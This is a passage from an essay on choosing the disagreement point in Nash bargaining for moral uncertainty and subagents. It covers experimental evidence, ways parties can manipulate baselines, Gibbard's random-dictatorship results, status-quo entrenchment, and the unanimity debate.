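*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked adults in the United States to choose the best compromise among three proposals from a local health department. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by making a medical visit cheaper. Some participants saw only numbers and others also saw charts, with 102 people in each of four conditions. In the main scenarios, every amount was 1, 51 or 101. In one of them, the proposals were worth (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51) to the three groups. The second proposal has the largest sum, but the Nash solution favours the third, which has the largest product.

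When the two rules favoured different proposals, participants chose the one with the larger product in 116 of 216 responses without charts, and in 145 to 165 of 216 with charts. They chose the one with the larger sum at most 38 times in any condition. The result without charts is less reliable, because many of those participants seem to have found the task hard. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, and guessing would have produced about 44.

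The main scenarios can't separate a preference for the Nash product from a preference for equality. With amounts of 1, 51 and 101, the product and the sum rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one gives 51 to every group and the other gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. The product favors the first, but someone who just dislikes leaving a group with almost nothing would choose it too. Moore and colleagues found the same trend with random amounts between 1 and 101, which is better evidence for the product. They also report that the product matched people's choices better than a sum with a penalty for inequality or a rule that does the most for the worst-off group.

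The study is much weaker evidence about the baseline. Moore and colleagues use only amounts of 1 or more and give the disagreement point as 1, but their formula multiplies the amounts themselves, so it measures gains from 0. This doesn't change which proposal the product favours in the main scenarios when the rules disagree, but it can with other amounts. For example, the product favours (2, 100, 100) over (25, 28, 28) if gains are measured from 0 (20,000 against 19,600), but favours the second proposal if they are measured from 1 (9,801 against 17,496).

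Every proposal also improved on the present for every group, so the wording of the task assumed a status-quo baseline, and no group ever had a reason to use its veto. To find out whether people think the present state should be the baseline, an experimenter would have to keep the proposals fixed and vary what happens if the groups fail to agree.

Anbarci and Feltovich changed what happens without an agreement, but they studied how people bargain for money, not what they consider fair. If two people with equal weights divide a fixed sum, the formula from the first section predicts that each person's share rises by 50p when their own fallback rises by £1, and falls by 50p when the other person's fallback rises by £1. The sizes of these two effects add up to a combined response of 1.

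*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) reports a first experiment in which fallbacks varied at random between 5% and 45% of the total. The combined response was about 0.4 when the two people each made one demand simultaneously, and about 0.6 when they could exchange offers freely. Standard models of risk aversion could not explain the shortfall, but a simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff could.

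People might ignore a fallback they got by luck, so participants earned theirs in a second experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017). The 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, turned words into numbers for 15p a word and then bargained in pairs over £10. Some had shorter words than others, and in about a quarter of the pairs one person earned a fallback of more than £5, so an even split would have paid that person less than the fallback. The table shows the combined response among pairs that reached agreement.

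| Way of bargaining | Both fallbacks below £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Free exchange of offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only the 0.87 is statistically compatible with the predicted 1. When people exchanged offers freely, 42% of agreements were even splits if neither fallback exceeded £5, compared with 8% if one did. So fallbacks had most of their effect when they made the obvious equal split unacceptable, which is closer to a floor than to the Nash formula. Lower fallbacks also moved the agreements somewhat, so they didn't act only as a floor.

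Using the Nash formula to predict what principals will do may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a good status quo. But participants received only small sums if talks failed, and people may defend a salary or border they have lived with for years much harder than a few pounds they have just earned.

### When no party can walk away

None of this evidence carries over easily to moral theories, which can't walk out of a negotiation or build a separate machine. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose the disagreement point for the quality of the resulting advice, so for them, whether a baseline would actually occur counts neither for nor against it.

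A bargaining solution doesn't need a real fallback either. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies a bargaining problem with no disagreement outcome and extends Nash's four conditions so that they select an agreement and a reference point together. The only solution that meets them picks the pair with the largest product of gains over the reference point. If Abdullah's two theories have equal credence, the agreement is the cash transfers and the reference point is the cruel rat experiments. The rule is precise and doesn't require him to say what would happen if talks failed, but he would have to judge his grants by how much they improve on a proposal that both theories reject.

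With a single agent, there is still a fact about what the agent will do if they never decide. A donor who keeps putting off the decision will let an existing standing order run, so the status quo is a realistic account of indecision. But a donor who follows the Nash solution will not stay undecided, so no theory has to make concessions to avoid that outcome.

Realism still matters because the baseline gives each party a veto, which needs some justification. A nation has a veto because nobody can make it sign a treaty. A theory with 1% credence has no such power, so a modeller who lets it block every departure from the present needs a moral reason. Protecting people's expectations is a possible reason, but theories in which promises and disrupted plans matter already count them in their utilities. Including these concerns in the baseline as well would impose them on theories in which they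 are unimportant.

Subagents are closer to principals in this respect. Someone who resolves to give up video games for a month may be playing again within days. The person's existing habits are then a real fallback, and a plan is unlikely to last unless it improves on those habits for every part of the person strong enough to undermine it.

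## What a party can gain by lying or by acting first

If a person's habits are the baseline for a plan, the part of that person that wants to play video games can gain by playing a lot before the plan is made. After a month of playing eight hours a day rather than two, it has a better fallback, and the part that wants to work has a worse one. Parties can also influence the other baselines, sometimes by misreporting what they want.

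### One agreement, moved in three ways

Suppose two parties with equal weights face the five options below. The first number is an option's utility to party 1 and the second is its utility to party 2.

| Option | Utilities |
|---|---|
| a, party 1's favourite | (1, 0) |
| b, party 2's favourite | (0, 1) |
| c, a compromise | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Doing nothing | (0, 0) |
| h, a hostile option | (0.99, −1) |

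Earlier choices have led to a status quo worth 0.4 to each party. Option h is almost as good as a for party 1, but for party 2 it is much worse than doing nothing. Both parties prefer a to h, so neither has an honest reason to choose h.

A lottery that picks c with probability t, and otherwise picks a, is worth 1 − 0.3t to party 1 and 0.7t to party 2. The Nash product is then

(1 − 0.3t − d₁) × (0.7t − d₂)

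which is largest when

t = [0.7(1 − d₁) + 0.3d₂] / 0.42

If the right side is 1 or more, the best available t is 1, and the parties choose c. When both parties are honest, the right side is 1.67 for inaction, where d = (0, 0); 1.19 for the random-dictator lottery, where d = (0.5, 0.5); and 1.29 for the status quo. The same calculation for lotteries between c and b gives the same numbers, so the parties choose c under all three baselines.

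Now suppose the baseline is the lottery and party 1 falsely names h as its favourite. The lottery would pick h or b with equal probability, so d₁ = ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0 = 0.495 and d₂ = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. The lie lowers party 1's fallback by 0.005 and party 2's by 0.5. The formula gives t = 0.7 × 0.505 / 0.42 = 0.842, so the agreement is an 84% chance of c and a 16% chance of a, worth about 0.748 to party 1 and 0.589 to party 2. Party 1 gains 0.048 by lying and party 2 loses 0.111, although the agent will never carry out h.

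With inaction as the baseline, naming h has no effect, but party 1 can gain by claiming that doing nothing is worth 0.5 to it. This moves d to (0.5, 0) and the result to (0.75, 0.583). Claims of up to 0.4 don't change the result. Above 0.4, party 1 gains 0.05 for every extra 0.1 it claims, so a claim of 0.9 gives (0.95, 0.117).

With the status-quo baseline, party 1 can gain by changing the current state before the talks. Suppose it moves that state to (0.5, 0.1). Then t = (0.35 + 0.03) / 0.42 = 0.905, and the result is about (0.729, 0.633). To achieve this, party 1 has to both raise its own fallback and lower party 2's. If it had only raised its own to 0.5, or only lowered party 2's to 0.1, the parties would still have agreed on c.

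| Baseline | What party 1 does | Disagreement point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Nothing dishonest or hostile | (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0) or (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Random dictator | Names h as its favourite | (0.495, 0) | (0.748, 0.589) |
| Inaction | Claims that inaction is worth 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.583) |
| Status quo | Moves the state to (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.729, 0.633) |

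The sizes of these gains depend on the numbers in the example, but the methods also differ in ways that don't depend on those numbers. The lie about h works only if the menu contains something like h. The lie about inaction always works in principle, and it is hard to disprove because only party 1 knows how much it minds failure. Moving the status quo is visible to everyone, and it harms party 2, which gets 0.1 instead of 0.4 until the parties agree.

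### Honest as a final rule but not as a baseline

Random dictatorship is well known for giving voters nothing to gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules that take voters' rankings of a finite list of options, with no ties allowed, and assign a probability to each option. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a higher expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other voters do. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. One kind depends on only one voter's ranking, and the other only ever chooses between two fixed options.

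An example of the second kind is to draw two options from a hat and take a majority vote between them. This is strategy-proof, but if the two options drawn were h and doing nothing, the parties in the example could end up with (0, 0) when both would prefer c. So Gibbard adds the condition that an option has no chance of winning if there is another option that every voter prefers to it. With at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this condition are random dictatorships in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

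A voter should name their true favourite because their ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and it then decides the whole outcome. If the lottery were the final decision, party 1 would expect 0.495 from naming h, instead of 0.5 from being honest.

When the lottery is only a baseline, the ballot also determines how much party 2 would lose by refusing a deal. A lie that increases this loss helps party 1 whenever the parties agree and hurts it only when they don't. If talks failed with probability q, the lie would bring party 1 an expected gain of 0.0475(1 − q) and an expected loss of 0.005q. Party 1 would therefore benefit on average unless talks failed more than about 90% of the time, and in the Nash model they never fail.

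Another of Gibbard's corollaries suggests that the problem is general. It covers rules that never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. With at least three options, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it always obeys the same voter. Random dictatorship fails this stricter condition, because both parties prefer c to a coin toss between a and b. So a rule based on voters' rankings can't remove the incentive to lie, share power among the voters and capture all the gains from compromise at once.

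This corollary doesn't cover the Nash solution, because the Nash solution uses utilities, which contain more information than rankings. But the example with h shows that a party can manipulate it, and restricting what parties can report doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) studies the allocation of items by lottery among people who can report only whether they like each item, and proves that someone can still gain under the Nash solution by lying.

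The random-ballot method of Heitzig and Simmons also uses the lottery as a fallback, but it is less exposed to this trick. Voters submit their consensus and favourite ballots together, so a secret vote for h can't influence how the others vote. A voter could announce such a vote in advance, but the others would have little reason to believe it, since naming a is better for that voter if consensus fails. The Nash formula takes the lottery as given and adjusts the agreement to it, whether or not the threat to vote for h is credible.

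Ties make things harder. If h were worth exactly 1 to party 1, party 1 could truthfully name it as a joint favourite, and the result would be (0.75, 0.583). Letting party 2 break the tie, as in the repair for Kira's tied dishes, would replace h with a and restore c. But party 1 could then claim to like h slightly more than a. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties keeps both efficiency and even a much weaker form of strategy-proofness. In a baseline, losing strategy-proofness matters more than losing efficiency, because the parties can bargain their way out of an inefficient outcome.

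### Random dictators for an AI system

Gibbard's result assumes that voters may have any strict ranking. With a narrower range of possible preferences, more rules can be strategy-proof. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine an AI system whose decisions affect many people, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of those decisions. A random dictatorship picks one person, with probabilities that the designer sets before seeing any reports, and uses the version of the system that is ideal for them.

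They prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to this lottery, provided that nobody is indifferent about any of the choices the system will face. Under this condition, some other rules are also strategy-proof, such as a separate majority vote on each choice. Instead of holding an actual lottery, the designer can use a single model that answers with the right frequencies. This can give everyone the expected utility they would get from the lottery, exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

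But the lottery can be very wasteful. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities the designer chooses, there are preferences for which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total welfare, unless the total counts only one person. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 from a certain answer and one person loses 200. That answer lowers total welfare by 101, but the lottery picks it 99% of the time.

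This worst case didn't occur in the four sets of human choices studied, where the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best total. Those choices concerned kidney allocation, food donations, responses from language models and trolley problems. The worst case is also less relevant to moral theories than to people, because measuring it requires adding utilities across parties. An agent with no common scale for two theories can't say how much total welfare the lottery loses, but can still see that (0.7, 0.7) is better than (0.5, 0.5) for both theories.

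Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a design close to a random-dictator baseline, which maximises total welfare while ensuring that nobody does worse than under the lottery. Their proof of honesty covers only the lottery itself, not a rule that uses it as a floor, so this design may leave room for the kind of lie that party 1 told about h.

### How far a liar can go

*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that bolder lies than the modest ones in the example can do much more. Armstrong calls the disagreement point the "default point" and assumes that it is set from outside, so no party can change it. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can still make the Nash solution select any option that both parties prefer to the default, just by claiming to prefer the default to every other option.

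When lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution may mix the liar's chosen option with another. Suppose the baseline is inaction and party 1 claims that c is worth −1 to it and b is worth −3. A lottery that gives c with probability μ and a otherwise then seems to be worth 1 − 2μ to party 1 and is worth 0.7μ to party 2. The product is largest when μ = ¼, so the agent picks a with probability ¾ and c with probability ¼. This lottery is really worth 0.925 to party 1 and 0.175 to party 2. By claiming even lower values for c and b, party 1 can bring its real payoff as close to 1 as it likes.

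In a later post, *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong extends the argument to every bargaining solution that depends only on utilities and a disagreement point. A liar can claim to have the utilities of any possible partner, and so get the outcome that the honest party would reach with that partner. The honest party's choice of bargaining solution therefore only determines the set of outcomes from which a well-informed liar will choose.

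The baseline limits which agreements are possible, since none can give party 2 less than its fallback. On the line between a and c, party 1 gets 1 − (3/7)y when party 2 gets y. Setting y to party 2's fallback gives the upper limit on what party 1 can get by lying about its utilities.

| Baseline | Party 2's fallback | Upper limit for party 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator, if h is unavailable | 0.5 | 0.786 |
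| Status quo at (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.829 |
| Inaction | 0 | 1 |
| Random dictator, if h is available | 0 | 1 |

Without h, the random-dictator baseline protects party 2 best, because party 2 has an even chance of getting its favourite whatever party 1 reports. Adding h to the menu removes that protection, and party 1 then does even better by exaggerating how much it likes h. If party 1 claims that h is worth 1.4, d becomes (0.7, 0), and the parties agree on an even chance of a or c, worth (0.85, 0.35).

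When both parties lie, they usually end up with the default. If each claims that doing nothing is worth 0.75 to it, no option appears good enough for both, and each gets 0 instead of the 0.7 it could have had. When the lies are about h, the parties can still reach agreement. Suppose party 2 has a hostile option of its own, worth (−1, 0.99), and both parties name their hostile options as favourites. Then d = (−0.005, −0.005) and they agree on c, but a failure to agree would now be much worse for each of them than before.

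Armstrong notes that his result does not apply to random dictatorship when it is the final rule. A liar can still choose from a set of outcomes, but an honest report would already produce the liar's best option. Armstrong suspects that all strategy-proof solutions are variants of random dictatorship and that they capture few of the gains from trade. The majority votes that Wojtowicz and colleagues study are an exception on their narrower domain. In general, though, a liar can gain more under solutions that leave more room for mutual gains.

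### Gifts and threats before the talks

A baseline that depends on the current state also affects what parties do before bargaining, and may even give them a reason to refuse gifts. An example comes from a discussion of *Gains from trade*, an earlier post in which Armstrong proposes his own bargaining solution. He imagines a republic that spans the galaxy meeting a slug that may own one leaf. Scaling both parties' utilities from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally would give the slug a large part of the galaxy's production.

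Armstrong's solution instead scales each party's utility so that its default is 0 and full control over the other party's decisions is 1, then maximises the sum. This favours the powerful, because the republic has almost nothing to gain from controlling the slug, so even a tiny change in what the republic has counts for a lot.

It also makes the default extremely important. Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource and Carol has 9, and each values every unit equally. Full control over Carol would bring Alice 9 more units, so each unit counts as 1/9 for Alice. Full control over Alice would bring Carol 10 more, so each unit counts as 1/10 for Carol. The sum is therefore largest when Alice gets all 19 units.

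Before Alice and Carol bargain, someone offers to give Alice 1 unit and Carol 3 if Alice agrees. The gift would make both of them richer, but Alice should refuse it. She would then have 11 units and Carol 12, so each unit would count as 1/12 for Alice and 1/11 for Carol, and Carol would get all 23 in the bargain. A reader who raised this case suggested fixing the default before the offer, because Carol would pay to control Alice's decision about the gift.

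Alice doesn't lose everything under the Nash solution, but a party can still end up worse off by accepting an improvement. Suppose two siblings with equal weights are dividing an inheritance, and each gets nothing until they settle. They would split it evenly. Now a lawyer offers an interim arrangement worth 0.05 of the inheritance to the first sibling and 0.25 to the second, which would continue if they never settled. If this becomes the status-quo baseline, the first sibling gets 0.05 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from turning the arrangement down, even though the arrangement helps them both.

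Threats work in the opposite direction, by making the fallback worse. Armstrong argues that the default distinguishes a threat from an offer, since a threat would worsen it and an offer would improve it. A party that can choose its own fallback has a reason to invent ways of hurting others. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous blogger Diffractor, describes a solution for parties who can pay each other and who choose their fallbacks with the later bargain in mind. Under that solution, if you acquire an action that costs you nothing and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

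### Who can cheat when the parties are moral theories

Moral theories can't lie, issue threats or refuse gifts, but the person who writes down how good each option is according to each theory may care about the result. Armstrong's liar has to know the other party's utilities. That is often difficult when the parties are principals, but an agent who assigns the utilities of all the theories already knows them.

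Anyone familiar with a moral theory can often tell whether it ranks h above a, so a false ranking is easier to detect than a false claim about strength of preference. Claims about strength, such as how bad doing nothing is compared with the difference between two vaccines, are much harder to dispute because few theories provide numbers. The inaction baseline therefore gives a biased agent more room to misstate a theory's preferences than a lottery does when each theory's favourite option is well documented. However, the Nash solution needs strengths of preference whichever baseline is used.

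The agent can also gain by acting first. For Ines, the forest owner, the Nash solution is always the baseline itself, so if the baseline is her existing plan, the solution will be whatever plan she adopted the week before. She could decide how much timber she wants to sell, call that her plan, and then consult her theories.

With the random-dictator baseline, outsiders can influence the result by adding options. In Abdullah's grant programme, the lottery baseline was (15, 5). The Nash solution gave the disease project a 78% chance and the vegan leaflets, worth (20, 0), a 22% chance. Suppose the leaflet charity also applies for money to block shipments of food aid that contain meat. Blocking the shipments would do slightly more for animals than the leaflets but badly hurt people, so its utilities are (20.1, −10).

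The new project becomes the favourite of the theory that counts all sentient animals, and the disagreement point moves to (15.05, 0). A lottery with probability s of the disease project, and otherwise the leaflets, now gives gains of 4.95 − 5s and 9s. Their product is largest when s = 0.495. The charity's second application has therefore raised the leaflets' chance from 22% to about 50%, although Abdullah will never fund the new project and no utilities were misreported.

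With inaction as the baseline, the extra application would have had no effect. The lottery is therefore the riskier baseline when other people control which options are available, while inaction is riskier when the agent is likely to misjudge or misstate how bad failure would be.

### Preventing manipulation

Armstrong's own suggestions are ways to guard against lies. A party can inspect the other's code, history or reactions to find out what it really wants, hide its own preferences, or deal with many partners at once so that no single lie exploits them all. Repeated dealings also help, because a liar who gets caught loses the others' trust. Hiding preferences doesn't work inside one agent, because the same person sees everything. Inspection is more promising, since other people can check an agent's account of a theory against what the theory's supporters have written.

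To stop parties from acting first, the modeller can set the baseline at an earlier date. If the date is before party 1 moved the state from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.1), the parties go back to c. Alice could accept her gift, and Ines would have to use the plan she had before she began to think about the question. But the parties must not foresee the date, or they will make their moves before it.

An earlier baseline can also fail to reflect what the parties can still do. If party 1 had moved the state to (0.8, 0.1), it would prefer that state to c and refuse to sign. An earlier date works among principals only if someone can undo what has happened since, or can force party 1 to accept less than it now has. Moral theories can't leave the bargain, so the agent can use any date, though it still needs a reason for choosing it. A fixed date also doesn't prevent lying, because party 1 can exaggerate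 how good the old state was as easily as how good the present one is.

The modeller could instead restrict which options a party may name as its favourite. A rule excluding any option that is worse for everyone than some other option would remove h, because a is better for both parties. But it wouldn't remove an option worth (1.01, −1), or the food-aid project on Abdullah's list.

A stricter rule excludes options that leave another party worse off than doing nothing. This removes both, but it gives the other parties a new opportunity to lie. Suppose party 2 claims that a is worth −0.01 to it, slightly worse than doing nothing. Party 1 must then name c, and the lottery between c and b gives d = (0.35, 0.85). That point is on the Pareto frontier, so it is also the agreement. With this small lie, party 2 has raised its utility from 0.7 to 0.85.

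Letting parties name lotteries as favourites solves this problem. Party 1 could name a 98.6% chance of a and a 1.4% chance of c, which party 2 would have to admit is no worse than doing nothing. On the reported utilities, d would be about (0.498, 0.5), and the agreement would again be c. The stricter rule is therefore workable, but it requires inaction as a prior baseline, which is hard to define. The rule also changes the lottery for theories that sincerely want opposite things. In Jane's case, funding fertility is worse than doing nothing according to anti-natalism, and funding contraception is worse according to total utilitarianism, so neither theory could name its real favourite.

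A third remedy, proposed by Diffractor, is to accept only fallbacks that each party would really carry out. If talks fail, each party should do what is best for itself given what the others are doing, not something it chose only because the others hate it. The disagreement point is then an equilibrium. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can coordinate using a shared random signal, partly because they are easier to compute.

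The remedy excludes h as party 1's fallback. If party 1 won the draw after talks had failed, it would choose a, which is worth 0.01 more to it. Treutlein (2023) gives a related argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for ignoring threats even when the other side has committed to them. He suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so they shouldn't measure their gains from a threatened outcome. Nash's threat game, which does measure gains from such an outcome, can leave a player worse off than if the players had never bargained. Diffractor's later ROSE values are another attempt to reduce the power of threats.

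But this test detects only bluffs, since a party that sincerely prefers (1.01, −1) to a would carry it out. The test also misses false claims about the value of inaction, because inaction follows whatever the party would have liked to do. And a party can sometimes gain under the test by changing its preferences in advance. A commenter on Diffractor's post makes this point and adds that if the parties always agree, it is hard to know what would happen after a failure. The commenter suggests looking at similar talks that did break down. Such cases are common among principals, but moral theories have no record of failed talks.

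With three or more parties, it is also unclear what they would do if bargaining failed. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players who each act alone get 5, 5 and 15. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two can get 8 each by making a deal without the third, who then gets 5. Using (5, 5, 15) as the disagreement point guarantees the third player at least 15, though the other two have no reason to accept this.

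Even two parties may have several fallbacks that pass the test. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight while the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight. Diffractor has no principled way to choose between such fallbacks. The drivers could bargain over which one to use, but they would need another baseline for that bargaining.

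## Does the status-quo baseline entrench the current state?

The main objection to the status-quo baseline is that it makes past decisions permanent. Setting the baseline at an earlier date stops parties from changing the current state before they bargain, but a party that likes that state can still refuse to leave it, however little weight the party has. In the quarter-circle example, such a refusal kept a theory with 90% credence at 0.6 or less.

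### Opposite ends of a line

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proves the simplest case. Suppose the options are points on a line from 0 to 1, such as possible tax rates. Some parties want 0 and the others want 1, and each party's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal. If the disagreement outcome is x, moving to any other point y gives the parties at 0 a gain of x − y and the parties at 1 a gain of y − x. One of these gains is always negative, so x is the only outcome that every party accepts, and it is the Nash solution.

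The result is the same if 99 parties want 0 and only one wants 1. Lotteries don't help either, because every party values a lottery over points on this line as much as the lottery's average point. Lotteries can help if returns increase, as in the earlier two-careers case, where both theories did better with a coin toss than with an even split.

Adding moderate parties doesn't break the deadlock, because the parties at the two ends keep their vetoes. Bargaining can move the outcome along the line only if the status quo lies outside the range of the parties' ideals. Suppose the status quo and the ideals of n parties are random draws from the same range. The status quo is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 points, so the chance that it comes first or last is 2/(n + 1). That is two thirds for two parties, a fifth for nine and 2% for 99.

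If the parties can agree to leave the status quo, the one whose ideal is nearer to it has the advantage. Fain and colleagues show that when two parties with equal weights bargain on a line, the Nash solution is the median of their two ideals and the disagreement outcome (here the status quo). With ideals at 0.2 and 0.6 and a status quo of 0.9, the parties agree on 0.6, which is the second party's ideal. If the status quo were 0, they would agree on 0.2, the first party's ideal.

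When parties want exactly opposite things, any baseline decides the outcome. The deadlock theorem holds wherever the baseline x comes from, and the random-dictator lottery also leaves such parties with nothing to trade. But the lottery at least changes when the agent's credences change, while the status quo depends on history, which may have had nothing to do with how plausible each theory is.

### Whoever minds the default least

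John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues for a future in which everyone's values have some influence. In a comment on the post, a member of the Rethink Priorities team behind the Moral Parliament Tool warned that anyone happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power. It is hard to reach any deal with anti-natalists if the default is no future at all, and people who like the status quo can oppose any large change if the default is for it to continue.

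The commenter used two worldviews to illustrate how sensitive the Nash solution is to the default. In the first, everyone's suffering matters in proportion to its amount. In the second, local concerns matter but immense suffering elsewhere does not. The table shows what each worldview gains from two options, with the first worldview's gain listed first.

| Default | Gains from A | Gains from B | Product for A | Product for B |
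|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 |

B wins if the default is the status quo and A wins if it is the worst outcome, although neither worldview's preferences have changed. The worst outcome is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first worldview but only 2 below it for the second. Measured from there, choosing A over B reduces the first worldview's gain by about 0.02% and raises the second's by half. A would win even if the 10,000 were much smaller. With the second worldview's loss held at 2, A has the larger product of gains whenever the worst outcome is more than 2 units below the status quo for the first.

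This is good evidence that defaults matter, but it isn't an example of entrenchment, since both options improve on the status quo for both worldviews. It is more useful for showing the problem with the obvious fix. Replacing the status quo with the worst outcome takes power away from parties that like the present and gives it to parties that can tolerate a catastrophe. One commenter in the discussion agreed that defaults are a problem, especially when many people are involved, and expected any workable method to sacrifice someone's interests or some desirable property.

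### The argument over unanimity

Political theorists have had a version of this dispute for much longer. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) defend a rule under which a group acts only if every member agrees. Economists had long studied the costs that factories and drivers impose on bystanders, and Buchanan and Tullock point out that voters impose such costs on one another too. In their example, many owners drill into the same pool of oil, and all would benefit from a limit on drilling. An owner with unusually modern equipment may welcome a limit but lose under the particular quotas that a majority chooses. Under majority rule, this owner can neither stop the decision nor claim compensation. Only a unanimity rule guarantees that nobody will bear such a cost.

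Buchanan and Tullock answer the fear of deadlock with compensation. Suppose smoke from a factory does 100 units of damage to nearby homes, and a filter would cost the factory 60. The factory will veto a law that makes it buy the filter. But the residents could pay it anything between 60 and 100 to install one, and both sides would gain. With equal weights, the Nash solution is a payment of 80. If bargaining costs nothing and the parties still cannot agree on a payment, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the harm was only apparent.

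Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, replies that nobody can design a political system in which people are subject only to decisions they have accepted. Only one of the possible outcomes can happen, and a government that does nothing has still chosen one, a point he takes from Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom. If the legislature passes no law, the residents live with smoke they never agreed to, just as the factory would otherwise live with a law it never agreed to. Requiring unanimity for changes therefore protects the consent only of those who prefer the status quo. In Rae's example, the rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when the alternative was to feed someone's sick child.

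Compensation meets only part of this objection. Suppose the law already guaranteed clean air. The factory would have to pay the residents at least 100 for permission to pollute, so it would buy the filter for 60 instead. The filter goes in under either baseline, but the baseline determines who pays for it:

| Starting point | Residents' result | Factory's result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Clean air, for a payment of 80 | Filter, and a profit of 20 |
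| Clean air | Clean air, for nothing | Filter, at a cost of 60 |

With smoke as the status quo, bargaining ends the smoke only if the residents can pay, and the deal leaves the factory 80 units richer than it would otherwise be. If the residents can raise only 50, the factory will refuse, and by Buchanan and Tullock's test the damage to the residents' lungs was never a real cost. Rae calls that part of their analysis incorrect, and it does seem to confuse how much people suffer with how much they can pay.

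Side payments can't settle a dispute about who should have the money. If one person has 90 and another has 10, the second must compensate the first for any transfer, which would mean giving the money back. This is the same deadlock as on the line, and the objection that the baseline entrenches the current state is strongest here.

Buchanan and Tullock did not want a legislature to decide everything unanimously, because the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise quickly as a group grows. If people choosing a constitution don't yet know which side of later disputes they will be on, they might all agree to let a majority settle many of those disputes. This is a good reason to allow some later decisions without unanimous consent, but it is less persuasive to someone born after the constitution was written who already knows that it works against them. Rae cites the philosopher William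 Godwin, who asked why a contract his father made before he was born should bind him.

Rae accepts that other voting rules also miss improvements and let some people impose losses on others. His argument therefore undercuts the claim that unanimity is neutral, but it doesn't establish which rule is better. He also identifies groups in which every member has a veto in practice, because the benefits of cooperation depend on everyone taking part. His examples include cartels, marriages and alliances between states of roughly equal strength. A government, by contrast, can coerce dissenters, tolerate them or find someone else to cooperate with. An agent with several moral theories is more like a government, since it can donate to a charity without the cooperation of a theory that objects.

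### Two people and one pizza

The same deadlock can occur inside one agent. In 2019 John Wentworth argued that a system which prefers whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy, isn't making a mistake, since nobody can exploit it by charging it for a series of trades that ends where it began. It behaves like a committee of subagents that must all consent to any change, much as Bewley's inertia assumption keeps a farmer with the present crop. Wentworth withdrew the claim in 2023, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee gives up gains its own members could have had.

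*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the disagreement that led to this reversal. One speaker thinks systems face strong pressure not to let others drain their resources, but no similar pressure to avoid preferences that depend on where they started. The other replies that such preferences make a system pass up benefits it could have had without giving anything up.

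In the example from 2023, Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza. They start with cheese and receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table gives their utilities and the chance of ending up with each pizza, first with vetoes and then with a contract.

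| Pizza | Utility to Lorell | Utility to Wentworth | Chance with vetoes | Chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Without a contract, Wentworth vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can benefit by signing a contract before the first offer arrives. Wentworth gives up his veto over moving from mushroom to anchovy. A random draw at signing decides whether Lorell gives up his veto over moving from anchovy to pepperoni, with a two-thirds chance that he does.

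That probability keeps the chance of anchovy at 9/64. If Lorell always gave up his veto, the chance would fall to 7/64 and most of the benefit would go to Wentworth. With the random draw, the contract only replaces a 3/64 chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. Each person's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28.

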